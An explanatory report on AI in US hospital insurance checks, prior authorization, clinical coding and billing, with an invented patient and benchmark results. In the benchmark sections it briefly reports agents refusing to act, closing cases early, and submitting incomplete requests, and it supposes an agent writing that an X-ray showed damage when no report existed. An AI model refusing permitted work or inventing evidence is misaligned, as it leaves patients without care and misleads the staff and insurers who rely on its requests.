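# Risks of AI in hospital insurance checks, clinical coding and billing

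## How a hospital visit becomes a paid claim

Hospitals in the United States earn most of their income by sending insurers a claim, a coded request for payment, after treating a patient. The insurer may be a private company or a public programme such as Medicare, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. Before treatment, hospital staff check that the patient has insurance and, for many procedures, ask the insurer for permission. Afterwards they turn the clinical record into codes, submit the claim, contest any refusal and bill the patient for the remainder. Hospital managers call this process the revenue cycle. Software has handled parts of it for decades, but since about 2023 hospitals have been adding language models and other artificial intelligence (AI) at nearly every step. Insurers also use AI to judge the same requests and claims. An error or bias in one of these tools can change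 who pays and how much, and sometimes whether the patient gets the treatment.

Most of the evidence comes from the United States because its payment rules tie money to coded details at several points and its public agencies publish data on the results. In Germany, statutory sickness funds also pay hospitals largely by category of case. In England, public NHS bodies pay hospitals through a mix of fixed sums and prices per coded treatment, and patients rarely see a bill.

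### From booking to approval

Helen Marsh, an invented patient, is 72 and has a worn-out hip, diabetes and heart failure. She belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, which is private. The US government pays such plans a fixed sum for each Medicare member, with more for members whose records show more illness. These plans covered 55 percent of eligible people in 2025, according to the November 2025 revision of *Medicare Advantage Program Payment System* (2024) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare payment.

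Helen phones the hospital's orthopaedic clinic, and a clerk books her appointment, perhaps with help from a model that predicts which patients will miss theirs. She photographs her insurance card, and text-recognition software copies her name, member number and plan into the registration record. A misread digit can cause errors at every later step. *AI in Health Information*, a chart from AHIMA, the professional association for health-records staff, lists automated data capture at this stage and some AI tool at each later one. The chart shows where tools could be used but doesn't count the hospitals that use them.

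The hospital next checks Helen's insurance by sending the insurer an electronic inquiry, and the reply gives her coverage and benefits. DataSpring's *2025 CAQH Index Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module* (2026), part of a regular survey of health-care paperwork, lists the inquiry and reply as standard messages 270 and 271. The check takes staff about 16 minutes by hand and 4 minutes when it is fully electronic, according to figures reprinted in the American Hospital Association's *The Case for Automating to Resolve Health Insurance Claim Denials*. That publication, sponsored by a vendor of AI billing software, argues that older scripts fail whenever a plan changes its terms and that "agentic" tools, which can choose their own next step, will cope better. When the electronic reply leaves a question open, some of these newer tools log in to the insurer's website or telephone its service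 line with a synthetic voice.

At the clinic, the surgeon examines Helen while an ambient scribe records their conversation with her consent. A language model then turns the recording into a draft note. The clinician is supposed to review, edit and sign this draft, as described in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout. Hospital staff will use the signed note to request approval, choose codes and, if necessary, argue with the insurer.

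The surgeon recommends a hip replacement. Helen's plan requires prior authorization, which means it will pay for the treatment only if the insurer approves it beforehand. Hospital staff put together a request with the planned procedure, the diagnosis and supporting records, and a language model can write the first draft. At the insurer, software may compare the request with the plan's coverage rules before a nurse or doctor looks at it. The insurer can approve the request, ask for more records or refuse. A refusal is called a denial, as is a later refusal to pay all or part of a claim. Helen's insurer asks for the X-ray report and approves the request after receiving it.

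### From the record to codes

Helen has the operation. On the second day fluid builds up in her lungs as her heart failure worsens, and the doctors treat her with intravenous drugs. She goes home on the fifth day, and her record passes to the hospital's medical coders.

Coders use standard code sets: ICD-10-CM for diagnoses, CPT for clinicians' services and procedures, and ICD-10-PCS for inpatient procedures reported by hospitals. Helen's stay needs both ICD-10-CM and CPT codes because it produces at least two claims. Medicare pays the hospital per discharge and pays physicians separately for their professional services, according to *Inpatient Prospective Payment System (IPPS)* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare.

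Hospitals use several kinds of AI software at this stage. Documentation-review software scans the record for gaps, such as a condition that laboratory results suggest but no doctor has written down, and prompts staff to query the doctor. Code-suggestion software proposes codes that a human coder accepts or changes. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes code-suggestion tools as already in widespread use. Autonomous coding software assigns the codes and releases the claim without a human coder looking at it. *The Evolution of Automated Medical Billing With Artificial Intelligence* names Nym Health, CodaMetrix and Fathom among the companies that sell automated coding, and reports that Nym serves more than 250 health-care facilities. GAO found few independent studies of how often such systems choose the right code.

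### How codes become money

The surgeon's payment for Helen's clinic appointment depends on the visit level, also called the E/M (evaluation and management) level. The level goes up to 5 and reflects how complex or how long the visit was. Medicare weights clinicians' services in relative value units (RVUs), which combine the clinician's work, the costs of running a practice and malpractice insurance, according to the health-policy research organisation KFF. A higher visit level carries more RVUs. If the note records that the surgeon weighed Helen's heart failure before recommending an operation, it may support a higher level than a note about the hip alone.

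The hospital's payment for the stay works differently. Suppose Helen's plan pays as traditional Medicare does, by diagnosis-related group (DRG), a category that sets one price for the whole stay, with extra money only in special cases such as extraordinarily costly stays. Her main diagnosis and her operation determine the broad group. The coders can also list up to 24 secondary diagnoses, and some of these count as complicating diagnoses (CCs, or MCCs for the major ones), which can move the stay into a better-paid DRG. The acute worsening of Helen's heart failure is the sort of diagnosis that can do this. MedPAC's *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024, revised November 2025) lists 346 basic groups for fiscal year 2026, most of them split by complicating diagnosis, for a total of 772 DRGs.

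Helen's insurer also has income that depends on her diagnoses. The government calculates a risk score for each Medicare Advantage member from age, recorded conditions and a few other characteristics, and pays the plan more for a higher score. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, point out that doctors and hospitals get a share of that money only if their contracts with the plan provide for it.

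So Helen's heart failure can raise the surgeon's fee, the hospital's payment and the plan's revenue. The plan has mixed motives, because a recorded diagnosis of heart failure brings in money through the risk score, while an acute episode on the hospital's claim costs the plan money, so it has reason to question that episode.

### The insurer's decision and Helen's bill

Before the hospital's billing office sends the claim, denial-prediction software may compare it with claims that insurers have refused and flag a likely problem, such as a missing authorization number, while staff can still fix it. The office then sends the claim as another standard message, the 837. The insurer's systems check Helen's membership, the authorization and the codes. The insurer then sends a payment, if it has decided to pay, and a remittance advice (the 835) that explains the amount.

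An insurer can pay a claim, deny it, or downcode it, which means replacing the billed code with a lower-paid one. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering the codes for many level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level.

Helen's plan accepts the operation but removes the acute heart failure diagnosis, saying her test results do not meet the medical criteria for it. Checking a coded diagnosis against such criteria, and not just confirming that a doctor wrote it down, is called clinical validation. The hospital appeals. A language model drafts the letter from the record and a template for that insurer, and a nurse corrects it and attaches the chest X-ray and the drug chart. The plan restores the diagnosis and pays the difference.

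Helen gets her final bill only after that, for whatever share her plan leaves to her. In traditional Medicare, she would have owed a deductible for the stay ($1,676 in 2025), regardless of the DRG. But a patient whose insurance charges a percentage of the price pays part of any increase that a costlier code brings. Hospitals also use AI at this last stage, to predict which patients are likely to pay.

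### Error, undercoding, upcoding and fraud

Arguments about AI and billing often go wrong because people use one word for several different events. Helen's heart failure can illustrate the differences between them.

If software picks up "heart failure" from a sentence about a patient's mother and codes it as the patient's own, that is an honest error. Honest errors can raise or lower a payment. If Helen's doctors had treated the acute episode but written only "heart failure", the hospital might have billed less than her care supported, which is undercoding. Dai and colleagues say that busy clinicians commonly leave out longstanding conditions or the detail that coding rules require. If a scribe captures the missing detail and a doctor confirms it, the coding is more complete, so the payment rises and the claim is correct.

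Upcoding means billing a higher-paid code than the patient's condition or care supports. The hospital would have upcoded if it had billed an acute episode for a patient whose heart failure stayed stable throughout. A badly designed template can cause upcoding without anyone intending it. Fraud also requires that someone knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Researchers use "upcoding" more loosely. Dai and colleagues at one point define it in Medicare Advantage as documenting additional diagnoses that raise risk scores, which would include diagnoses the patient really has.

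Coding intensity is how much severity or complexity the codes show for a given set of patients, whether or not it is justified. It is also what researchers can most easily measure. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) attributes high coding intensity in those plans to several causes, including fuller documentation and fraudulent diagnostic data, and says that these often cannot be separated using the available data. If coded severity rises after a hospital installs an AI tool, the rise alone therefore does not show whether the old claims were too low or the new ones are too high. To find out, researchers must compare the codes with the patients' actual condition, usually by reviewing their charts.

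### How many hospitals use these tools

The best current figures on AI adoption come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). It uses a survey of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025, weighted to represent the country's nonfederal acute care hospitals. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) reports an older, smaller survey of 43 non-profit health systems from the fall of 2024, but it separates pilots from working tools.

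| Task | Health systems piloting or developing, fall 2024 (Poon and colleagues) | Health systems using it at least in limited areas, fall 2024 (Poon and colleagues) | Hospitals using it, 2025 (Richwine and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient notes | 40% | 60% | 73% |
| Assigning or suggesting billing codes | 38% | 45% | 45% |
| Prior authorization | 59% | 20% | 30% |
| Reviewing whether care is necessary (utilization review) | 44% | 22% | no figure |
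| Scheduling | 52% | 10% | 53% |
| Simplifying or automating billing | no figure | no figure | 53% |

The columns do not show a trend, because a health system may own many hospitals and the questions differed. On scheduling, Poon and colleagues asked about automated booking, whereas the federal question also covered predicting no-shows. The questionnaire's only example of a billing tool was a model that predicts how likely patients are to pay, so the 53 percent for billing is weak evidence of how many hospitals let software prepare claims. In 2024, only 23 percent of the health systems with revenue-cycle AI under way reported a high degree of success, compared with 53 percent for clinical documentation.

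*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier federal report, found that 61 percent of hospitals using predictive AI used it for billing in 2024 and 67 percent used it for scheduling. Those hospitals were 71 percent of the total, so roughly 43 percent of all hospitals used it for billing. The 2025 survey also counted AI outside the electronic health record, so the size of any increase since 2024 is uncertain.

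In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 28 percent of 1,342 physicians said they used AI to document billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, up from 21 percent of 1,183 in 2024. GAO repeats this as a figure for clinicians who use AI for documentation or coding, but the survey covered only physicians, and one who uses an AI scribe and never touches a billing code would still count. A hospital can answer yes when only some of its doctors have the tool, which helps explain why the figure for hospitals is higher, at 73 percent.

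Figures for insurers are much weaker. DataSpring reports that nearly 60 percent of medical plans used AI in 2025. Its figures for particular tasks must be shares of those AI users, of which 78 percent used it to process prior authorization requests and 67 percent to detect fraud, waste and abuse. All the task percentages for medical plans are multiples of one ninth, so they are probably based on answers from nine plans.

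## Insurance checks and approval requests before the visit

An insurance check starts with an electronic inquiry, the 270, which contains the patient's name, date of birth and member number. The insurer's computer looks for a matching member and returns a reply, the 271. The reply typically shows whether coverage is active, the name of the plan, how much remains of the deductible (the amount the patient must pay before the plan starts paying) and the patient's share of the cost for broad types of service, such as an office visit or a hospital stay.

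### What the electronic reply leaves out

Both messages belong to X12, a family of standard formats for exchanging business data. But according to *The Emerging Risk of AI-Enabled Healthcare Fraud* (Amador Medina, Gong and colleagues, 2026), each insurer issues its own "companion guide" on applying the format, so hospitals have to manage dozens of slightly different workflows.

Even a correct reply is often incomplete. It may not show whether a particular operation needs prior authorization, whether the surgeon belongs to the plan's network, how many covered therapy sessions the patient has already used, or whether a second insurer should pay first. It describes coverage only at the time of the inquiry, and insurers do not treat it as a promise to pay. In Helen Marsh's case, the reply could show that her Medicare Advantage plan was active and how much of the cost of a hospital stay she would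 owe. The clerk would still have had to check the plan's website or call the plan to learn that a hip replacement requires approval.

Amador Medina and colleagues note that US insurance cards usually have no chip or barcode. In a hospital without card-reading software, someone therefore has to copy the details by hand and can easily get them wrong.

Other software searches for insurance that the patient did not mention. It takes the name, birth date and address from the registration record, sends inquiries to likely insurers and scores how closely any member it finds matches the patient's details. This can spare patients a large bill if, for example, they arrive unconscious or do not know they are enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

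Agents that use insurers' websites or phone lines to fill gaps in the 271 must turn what they find into fields in the hospital's record. A phone call is harder to check afterwards than a website visit, because the hospital may have only the agent's own transcript to compare with the record.

Cost-estimation tools then combine the patient's benefits with the price the hospital has agreed with the insurer. Suppose a scan costs $2,000, and the patient has $500 of deductible left and pays 20 percent after that. The patient owes $500 plus 20 percent of the remaining $1,500, or $800. If the software wrongly treats the deductible as already paid, it quotes $400, and the patient later gets a bill for twice the estimate.

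### How a wrong insurance record reaches the patient

Some errors start with the insurer. In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI) held a workshop on administrative AI with leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. Its account of the workshop, *Administrative AI* (2026), lists late enrolment data among the reasons that hospitals cannot confirm coverage when the patient is in front of them. A person who changes jobs may not appear in the new insurer's system for some time, so the clinic may postpone the appointment or ask for full payment in advance. An old plan can also look active after it has ended. The hospital then treats the patient, the old insurer denies the claim, and the patient may be billed despite having been insured all along. AI cannot read data that the insurer has not entered yet, but it can repeat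 the coverage check every day until the visit, which a busy clerk is unlikely to do.

Software can itself introduce matching errors. When it searches for coverage that a patient hasn't disclosed, it may pick another person with the same name and a similar birth date. The hospital then sends the patient's medical details to a stranger's insurer. If that insurer pays, the stranger's claims history shows care they never had, and a claim may reach the patient's own plan too late to be accepted. PHTI also reports mismatched names, addresses and plan names between insurers' and hospitals' systems, often because people typed them in by hand.

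The software can also pick the wrong plan for the right person. Helen still has a traditional Medicare card from before she joined her private plan. If she photographs that card, the registration record may show traditional Medicare, which has historically not used prior authorization to control the use of care. Nobody then asks her private plan to approve the hip replacement. Medicare refuses the claim because the private plan is responsible, and the private plan refuses it because nobody sought approval. Whether Helen owes anything depends on her plan's rules and the hospital's contract, but she may spend months sorting it out.

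A tool can also misread benefits that the insurer reported correctly. It might apply "no authorization required" to an operation when the line referred only to office visits, and the hospital would discover the mistake when the insurer denied the claim. If a cost estimate is too high, the patient may cancel care they could have afforded.

Insurance checks are more complicated when a patient has two insurers, because rules determine which one pays first. *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that act on behalf of patients, includes a person with both Medicare and Medicaid who needs a new walker. The agent has to find out which plan pays, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. It can fail by not getting the walker, or by getting it through an invalid route. The second failure is easier to miss because the patient goes home with the walker. If the supplier has billed Medicaid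 first when Medicare should have paid, Medicaid can refuse the claim or demand its money back, and the supplier may then ask the patient to pay.

No independent researcher appears to have published error rates for any of these AI tools. There are no public figures for how often card readers get a digit wrong, coverage searches match the wrong person, or phone agents record the wrong benefit. DataSpring's figures of 16 and 4 minutes per check measure time, not accuracy. PHTI names late data and mismatches as problems but does not count them.

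Hospitals should want those numbers because small error rates at each step compound. Suppose an insurance check has five steps: reading the card, finding the member, reading the benefits, putting the insurers in order and checking whether the treatment needs approval. If each step goes right 98 percent of the time and the steps fail independently, all five go right in 0.98⁵ of visits, or about 90.4 percent. The other 9.6 percent have at least one error, which is about 19 patients a day at a clinic with 200 daily visits. To bring the share of visits with an error down to 1 percent, each step would have to be right about 99.8 percent of the time.

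In practice, the steps rarely fail independently. One misread member number can cause errors in every later step, so the errors would affect fewer patients, with several errors each. In the extreme case where all five steps fail on the same visits, only 2 percent of visits would have an error. A hospital can therefore learn little from a vendor's accuracy figure for a single step about how many patients will have a wrong record, and has to check whole visits instead.

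### How an agent prepares an approval request

Once the hospital knows the plan, staff or an agent must find out whether the treatment needs approval. According to PHTI, four large US insurers between them require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3 percent of those codes. The medical criteria also differ between insurers. For a hip replacement, one plan might want an X-ray report and evidence that physiotherapy has failed, while another might also ask how long the patient tried it.

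The agent retrieves the plan's criteria and searches the medical record for evidence on each one, then a language model drafts the letter to the insurer. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three models each wrote a letter for the same 45 invented patients, 135 in all. The researchers scored the letters against six criteria, checked the scores by hand and looked separately for eight administrative elements that real requests contain. They found the clinical content strong and the administrative parts weak. A hospital doctor who reviews the draft may miss the administrative gaps, because doctors are well placed to catch medical mistakes but may not know which form or reference number a given insurer wants.

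Simpler tools only write the letter and leave the rest to staff. An agent also fills in the insurer's form, attaches the records, submits the request, watches for a reply and responds if the insurer wants more information. PHTI reports that only 40 percent of prior authorization transactions are automated and that most of the others still go by phone or fax, so an agent may have to work with several systems that were not designed to exchange data. The potential saving in labour is large. *BABA-Bench* cites an estimate that prior authorization takes about 13 hours of physician and staff time a week.

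An agent must also recognise when not to submit a request. Helen's first request lacked her X-ray report, so the insurer had to ask for it. A careful agent would have noticed the gap and told the clinic, whereas a careless one might send the request anyway and add days of delay, or write that the X-ray showed severe joint damage when the file contained no report. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when to hold back a request, using a simulated insurer website for genome-sequencing requests, of which insurers deny roughly one in five. Some of the invented patients' records contain errors the agent cannot fix, and the correct response is to stop and report the problem.

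### χ-Bench

The most detailed public test of this work is *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 20 health-care applications with 50 invented patients and about 90 invented health workers. Agents operate the applications through 87 software tools and can consult a 1,290-document handbook of work procedures, insurance policies and medical criteria. Clinicians and managers at Johns Hopkins helped to develop the handbook. Chen and several co-authors work at the company Actava AI, and others work at Johns Hopkins Medicine, Stanford and elsewhere.

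The test has 75 tasks, with 25 in each of three areas: preparing a hospital's request for approval, reviewing a request for the insurer, and care management, in which a nurse contacts a patient and plans follow-up. A language model generated the candidate cases. Automatic checks narrowed 523 candidates to 172, and the researchers chose 75 of these after human review. At least one practising health worker reviewed each task. A person needs an average of 21 steps to finish a task.

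Most of the 25 hospital tasks involve missing evidence. In 12, the request is incomplete and the agent must track down the missing documents. In 5, the record does not contain enough medical evidence, so the agent must go back to the clinician before submitting anything. The other 8 only require the agent to assemble and submit a complete request.

One task concerns a 67-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer whose doctors want a PET/CT scan to see how far it has spread. The insurer requires four kinds of document. The consultation note and an earlier CT scan meet its requirements. The pathology report is in the hospital's files, but nobody attached it to the request. The fourth, a statement of how the scan would change his treatment, does not exist yet. The agent must attach the report, ask for the statement and resubmit the request.

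Chen and colleagues count an attempt as a pass only if it passes two assessments. The first is a set of fixed checks on the simulator's records, including the final status of the case, the required documents and any changes the agent made to cases outside its task. In the second, a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, grades the reasoning against the relevant policy sections by majority vote over three runs.

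The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and agent software, with three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest overall score, 28.0 percent (95 percent confidence interval 19.6 to 36.9), but it was not the best at the hospital's side of the work.

| Model, in its developer's own agent software | All 75 tasks, average per attempt | 25 hospital requests, average per attempt | Hospital requests passed at least once in three attempts | Hospital requests passed all three times |
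|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.0% | 18.7% | 24% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2% | 24.0% | 28% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.4% | 24.0% | 32% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 40% | 16% |

GPT-5.5 did best on hospital requests, passing 10 of the 25 tasks at least once but only 4 every time. A hospital that tried it once on each kind of case could therefore be misled, because the agent might not succeed again with the same file. Across all 75 tasks, no agent passed more than 18.7 percent on all three attempts.

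Chen and colleagues then had one GPT-5.5 agent prepare requests for the hospital and another review them for the insurer, on 23 of the hospital tasks. The hospital agent had passed 30.4 percent of these tasks when working alone. With the insurer's agent involved, a pass required both sides to get everything right, and no task passed. In 18 tasks the insurer's medical director never completed a decision, and in 2 the hospital's agent never submitted the request. Five tasks called for a conversation between the hospital's doctor and the insurer's doctor, but no agent requested one.

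Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts a case only if both sides succeed. GPT-5.5 passed 32 percent of the insurer tasks on their own. If success on each side were independent, both would succeed about 10 percent of the time, or in roughly 2 of 23 cases, which is not far above the actual result of zero. The 18 unfinished decisions are more informative. They suggest that most patients' requests would have stalled rather than received a wrong answer, and a stalled request can be as bad as a refusal for someone waiting for treatment.

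The agents also did worse when the researchers gave them all 25 hospital cases in one session. GPT-5.5's score fell from 29.3 to 8.0 percent and Claude Opus 4.7's from 24.0 to 8.0 percent, and neither submitted any requests. In the sessions the researchers inspected, the agents typically had about 21 cases open at once and left most of them unfinished. A hospital could avoid this by starting a new session for each patient.

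Of 5,886 failed attempts across all three areas, 35.4 percent involved a wrong medical or procedural judgement and 23.3 percent lacked a required final action. In another 15.6 percent, the agent ran out of time, got stuck repeating steps, closed the case too early or refused to act. It misapplied the wording of a policy in 13.2 percent. Only 0.8 percent involved invented facts, so a hospital that checks only for invented facts would miss nearly all of these failures.

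These scores don't estimate how often agents would fail on a hospital's ordinary requests, because the researchers deliberately selected long and varied cases. Most of the hospital tasks also begin with something missing, whereas insurers initially deny only about one request in ten, according to PHTI. Without a full human comparison, nobody knows how many of the 75 tasks an experienced clerk would pass under the same strict rules. The scores also depend partly on the grader. When GLM-5.2, a model from another developer, regraded the attempts, the top score fell from 28.0 to 21.8 percent while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9 percent, which almost erased the gap between them.

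### HealthAdminBench and newer models

In χ-Bench, agents call software functions directly, but many real agents have to work through screens made for people. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four imitation websites: a medical record system, two insurers' websites and a fax service. The team came from Stanford and Kinetic Systems, a company whose employees volunteered their time. Of the benchmark's 135 tasks, 60 are on prior authorization, and some of these ask the agent to check coverage or decide whether a referral needs approval. Those that do are the closest either benchmark comes to measuring insurance checks, but the published results do not report them separately.

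The researchers divided the tasks into 1,698 checks, and an agent must pass every check in a task to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's own software for operating a computer, completed the most tasks, with 36.3 percent overall and 38.3 percent of those on prior authorization. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's equivalent software, passed the most individual checks, 82.8 percent, but completed only 26.7 percent of the tasks.

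Tasks average between 12 and 13 checks. If GPT-5.4 failed each check independently 17.2 percent of the time, it would complete only about 9 percent of tasks of that length. It completed more than that, so its failures must have been concentrated in certain tasks. A hospital could benefit from this if it can identify such cases in advance and give them to staff.

Bedi and colleagues reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's attempts to see what went wrong. The agent often reached an insurer's form and found that it needed something from the medical record, but it rarely went back for it, as a person would. It also avoided downloading and uploading files, and forgot details it had seen earlier despite having a notepad for saving them. Stanford Medicine's *The 1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) adds that agents carried on when they should have stopped, and sometimes tried to submit or fax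 incomplete documents.

Newer models have scored higher, but under different test conditions. Anthropic ran HealthAdminBench on its own models for the Claude Mythos 5 system card, a technical report on the model's abilities and risks released in June 2026. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026), a leaderboard page, lists scores of 51.9 percent for both Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and 45.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic used its own version of the test, gave the agents written guides to each website and ran each model once. Opus 4.8 graded the free-text answers, including its own. Anthropic warns that these scores are not directly comparable with those on the published leaderboard.

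The changed conditions could account for much of the gain. According to Steel.dev, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 14.8 percent when it worked from screenshots in the researchers' standard software and 51.9 percent when it received a text description of the buttons and fields. Agents in that software passed more than 90 percent of tasks when given step-by-step instructions for each one. So the agents can mostly operate the websites, and their main difficulty is working out what each case requires. Bedi and colleagues also trained a freely available model, Qwen 3.5, on 100 of the tasks, which raised its score on the other 35 from about 17 to 40 percent. However, real insurers' websites change their layout and rules, and require security codes that the test leaves out.

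It is unclear how today's best models would do. Anthropic's system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, has no section on HealthAdminBench, and the newest models in the published χ-Bench results include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A hospital choosing an agent now would have to test the current version on its own cases.

### What happens when both sides automate

The kind of request determines whether better agents would make prior authorization cheaper. PHTI sorts requests by whether the paperwork is in order and whether the medical case fits the insurer's criteria.

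| | Medical case fits the criteria | Medical case is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperwork complete and accurate** | Straightforward, lowest cost. Example: an MRI for well-documented back pain | Clinically contentious, high cost. Example: 18 physical therapy sessions when the guideline supports 12 |
| **Paperwork missing or mismatched** | Administratively burdensome, medium cost. Example: a justified follow-up scan with a document missing | Both problems, highest cost. Example: a cancer drug for an unapproved use, with incomplete records |

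AI should help most with requests that meet the medical criteria but have faulty paperwork, because software can find a missing report without having to resolve a medical disagreement. But the hospital and insurer may not know whether paperwork is the only problem until the review is under way. An error in the insurance check, such as a mismatched member record, can hide the fact that a request meets every medical criterion and so delay its approval.

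PHTI estimates that each round of submission costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the hospital or clinic $20 to $30. The total is $60 to $80 per round, so a request that needs a second round costs about twice as much.

AI can make each round of an approval request cheaper for one side and thereby lead to more rounds. A hospital might spend $25 on a submission while the insurer spends $45. If an AI agent halves the hospital's cost but the request now goes back and forth three times, the hospital spends $37.50 and the insurer $135. The total rises from $70 to $172.50, even though the hospital's software works as advertised. The insurer can automate its own reviews to lower its cost per round, but that removes a reason to limit the number of rounds.

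Several participants in PHTI's workshop said this was already happening. They described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about a single request. One health-care provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions" and that the review queue kept growing. Participants also worried that AI-written justifications could lead insurers to approve more requests and so increase spending. The extra spending would be a problem only if the treatment was unnecessary, since some of those patients would be getting care that insurers would previously have denied because the request was poorly written.

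The workshop is useful evidence that people in the business see a problem, but it cannot show how large the problem is. Participants spoke on condition of anonymity, and PHTI gives no count of messages per request before and after AI. PHTI concludes that AI may have lowered costs for individual organisations but has not reduced the system's total cost. It also finds no evidence yet that the average cost per claim has fallen once the price of the AI is included.

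Some pilots instead try to settle the request during the visit, before a faulty one can go out. The software reads the clinical documentation as the doctor produces it, compares it with the insurer's policy and either returns an approval or shows what is missing. In PHTI's physical therapy example, it could show the doctor that the insurer would approve 12 of 18 sessions immediately and what evidence the other 6 would need. The insurer Highmark is developing such a system with Abridge, which makes ambient scribes, and Optum has a platform called Optum Real.

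Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits for insurers and employers, tested a tool called PreCheck Prior Authorization with the Cleveland Clinic. PHTI reports that appeals fell by 88 percent and denials for missing information by 68 percent, but both figures come from the organisations that ran the pilot. Total denials must have fallen by less than 68 percent unless other kinds of denial fell at least as steeply. The drop in appeals is also hard to interpret without knowing what happened to the patients. Appeals fall when insurers make fewer wrong refusals, but they would also fall if doctors gave up on requests that the software had marked as unlikely to succeed. A doctor might also accept 12 sessions for a patient who needs 18, and no denial would be recorded.

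The pilots and the bot wars may both be real. In the Cleveland Clinic pilot, which handled requests for drugs, the company that applied the rules worked with the clinicians who had to meet them. Most hospitals deal with many insurers, each with its own criteria, and hospitals and insurers buy their software separately. PHTI calls the current real-time systems narrow and not yet ready to expand, because a general version would have to reconcile many insurers' policies, some of them proprietary. Federal rules due in 2027 will require many plans to exchange requests and decisions electronically, but insurers can still set different medical criteria.

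## How accurately AI assigns billing codes

A coding program reads a clinical record and returns a list of codes. It picks the diagnosis codes from the ICD-10-CM catalogue, which has 74,719 codes according to *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026). The claim for Helen Marsh's hospital stay has room for 25 of them.

### What a coder has to decide

The codes form a tree in which each added character narrows the diagnosis. M62 covers various disorders of muscle, M62.83 covers muscle spasm and M62.830 covers muscle spasm of the back. Only codes at the ends of the branches are valid for billing, and the patient's record has to support every step along the branch.

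Codes for similar conditions can be far apart in the tree. Motzfeldt, Edin and colleagues (2025), in *Code Like Humans*, point out that sepsis appears 39 times across several chapters. For example, A22.7 is sepsis from anthrax and T81.44 is sepsis after a procedure. Human coders therefore start from an alphabetical index of medical terms and look up each candidate in the full list. Notes in that list show which codes exclude each other, which must come first and which need a companion code. Alzheimer's disease is coded before the dementia it causes, and an injury may need extra codes for its cause and the place where it happened. The official guidelines run to 115 pages, and a professional coder takes about half an hour on average to code an inpatient stay.

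### Scoring one note

Suppose a note on Helen's stay reads: "Right hip replacement for osteoarthritis. Type 2 diabetes, takes metformin. Acute on chronic diastolic heart failure on day 2, given intravenous furosemide. Chest X-ray shows no pneumonia." An expert assigns four diagnosis codes and the software assigns five.

| Code | Meaning | Expert | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| M16.11 | Osteoarthritis of the right hip | yes | yes |
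| E11.9 | Type 2 diabetes without complications | yes | yes |
| Z79.84 | Long-term use of oral diabetes drugs | yes | yes |
| I50.33 | Acute on chronic diastolic heart failure | yes | no |
| I50.32 | Chronic diastolic heart failure | no | yes |
| J18.9 | Pneumonia | no | yes |

If the software assigns five codes to a note and finds three of the four correct ones, its precision is 0.60, the share of its codes that are correct (3 of 5). Its recall is 0.75, the share of the correct codes that it found (3 of 4). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. Exact match is stricter and gives credit only when the whole list is right, so this note scores zero.

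The software chose a neighbouring code for Helen's heart failure and added a code for pneumonia, which the X-ray had ruled out. If it had listed only one of these wrong codes with its three correct ones, F1 would have been 0.75 in either case, although the two errors have different consequences. The neighbouring code leaves out the acute episode, so the hospital may be paid less than it earned, but a reviewer who opens the record will quickly see the mistake. The pneumonia code is a false statement about Helen that could stay in her insurance history. Pneumonia, like acute heart failure, counts as a major complicating diagnosis, so a claim that lists it instead could even bring in the right amount of money, and nobody would have a financial reason to check the claim again.

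F1 also ignores the order of the codes, although the main diagnosis helps to determine the DRG. It gives the same weight to a code that changes the payment by thousands of dollars as to one that doesn't affect the payment.

### Keyword rules and trained classifiers

The oldest coding programs match phrases in clinical notes, such as "type 2 diabetes", to codes. Programmers list the phrases and add rules, for example to skip a phrase that follows "no evidence of". These programs cannot produce a code that doesn't exist, and staff can trace each result to a rule. But they miss any wording the programmers didn't list, and clinical notes contain many abbreviations and misspellings.

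Trained classifiers instead learn from notes that human coders have already coded. For each code on its list, the classifier weighs the passages most relevant to that code, computes a score and assigns the code if the score passes a threshold. Most of this research uses MIMIC, a collection of anonymised records from one Boston hospital. The standard classifier, PLM-ICD, dates from 2022. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.60 for it on an older set of MIMIC records. That figure pools all the coding decisions (micro-F1), so common codes dominate it. With every code weighted equally (macro-F1), the figure was 0.28.

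A classifier can only assign codes that appear in its training data, and MIMIC contains about a tenth of all ICD-10-CM codes, according to Motzfeldt and colleagues. The classifier also learns the habits of the hospital that supplied the notes. In *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, Yuan, Strong and colleagues (2025) tested PLM-ICD on outpatient notes, which are shorter and less structured, and it scored only 0.25.

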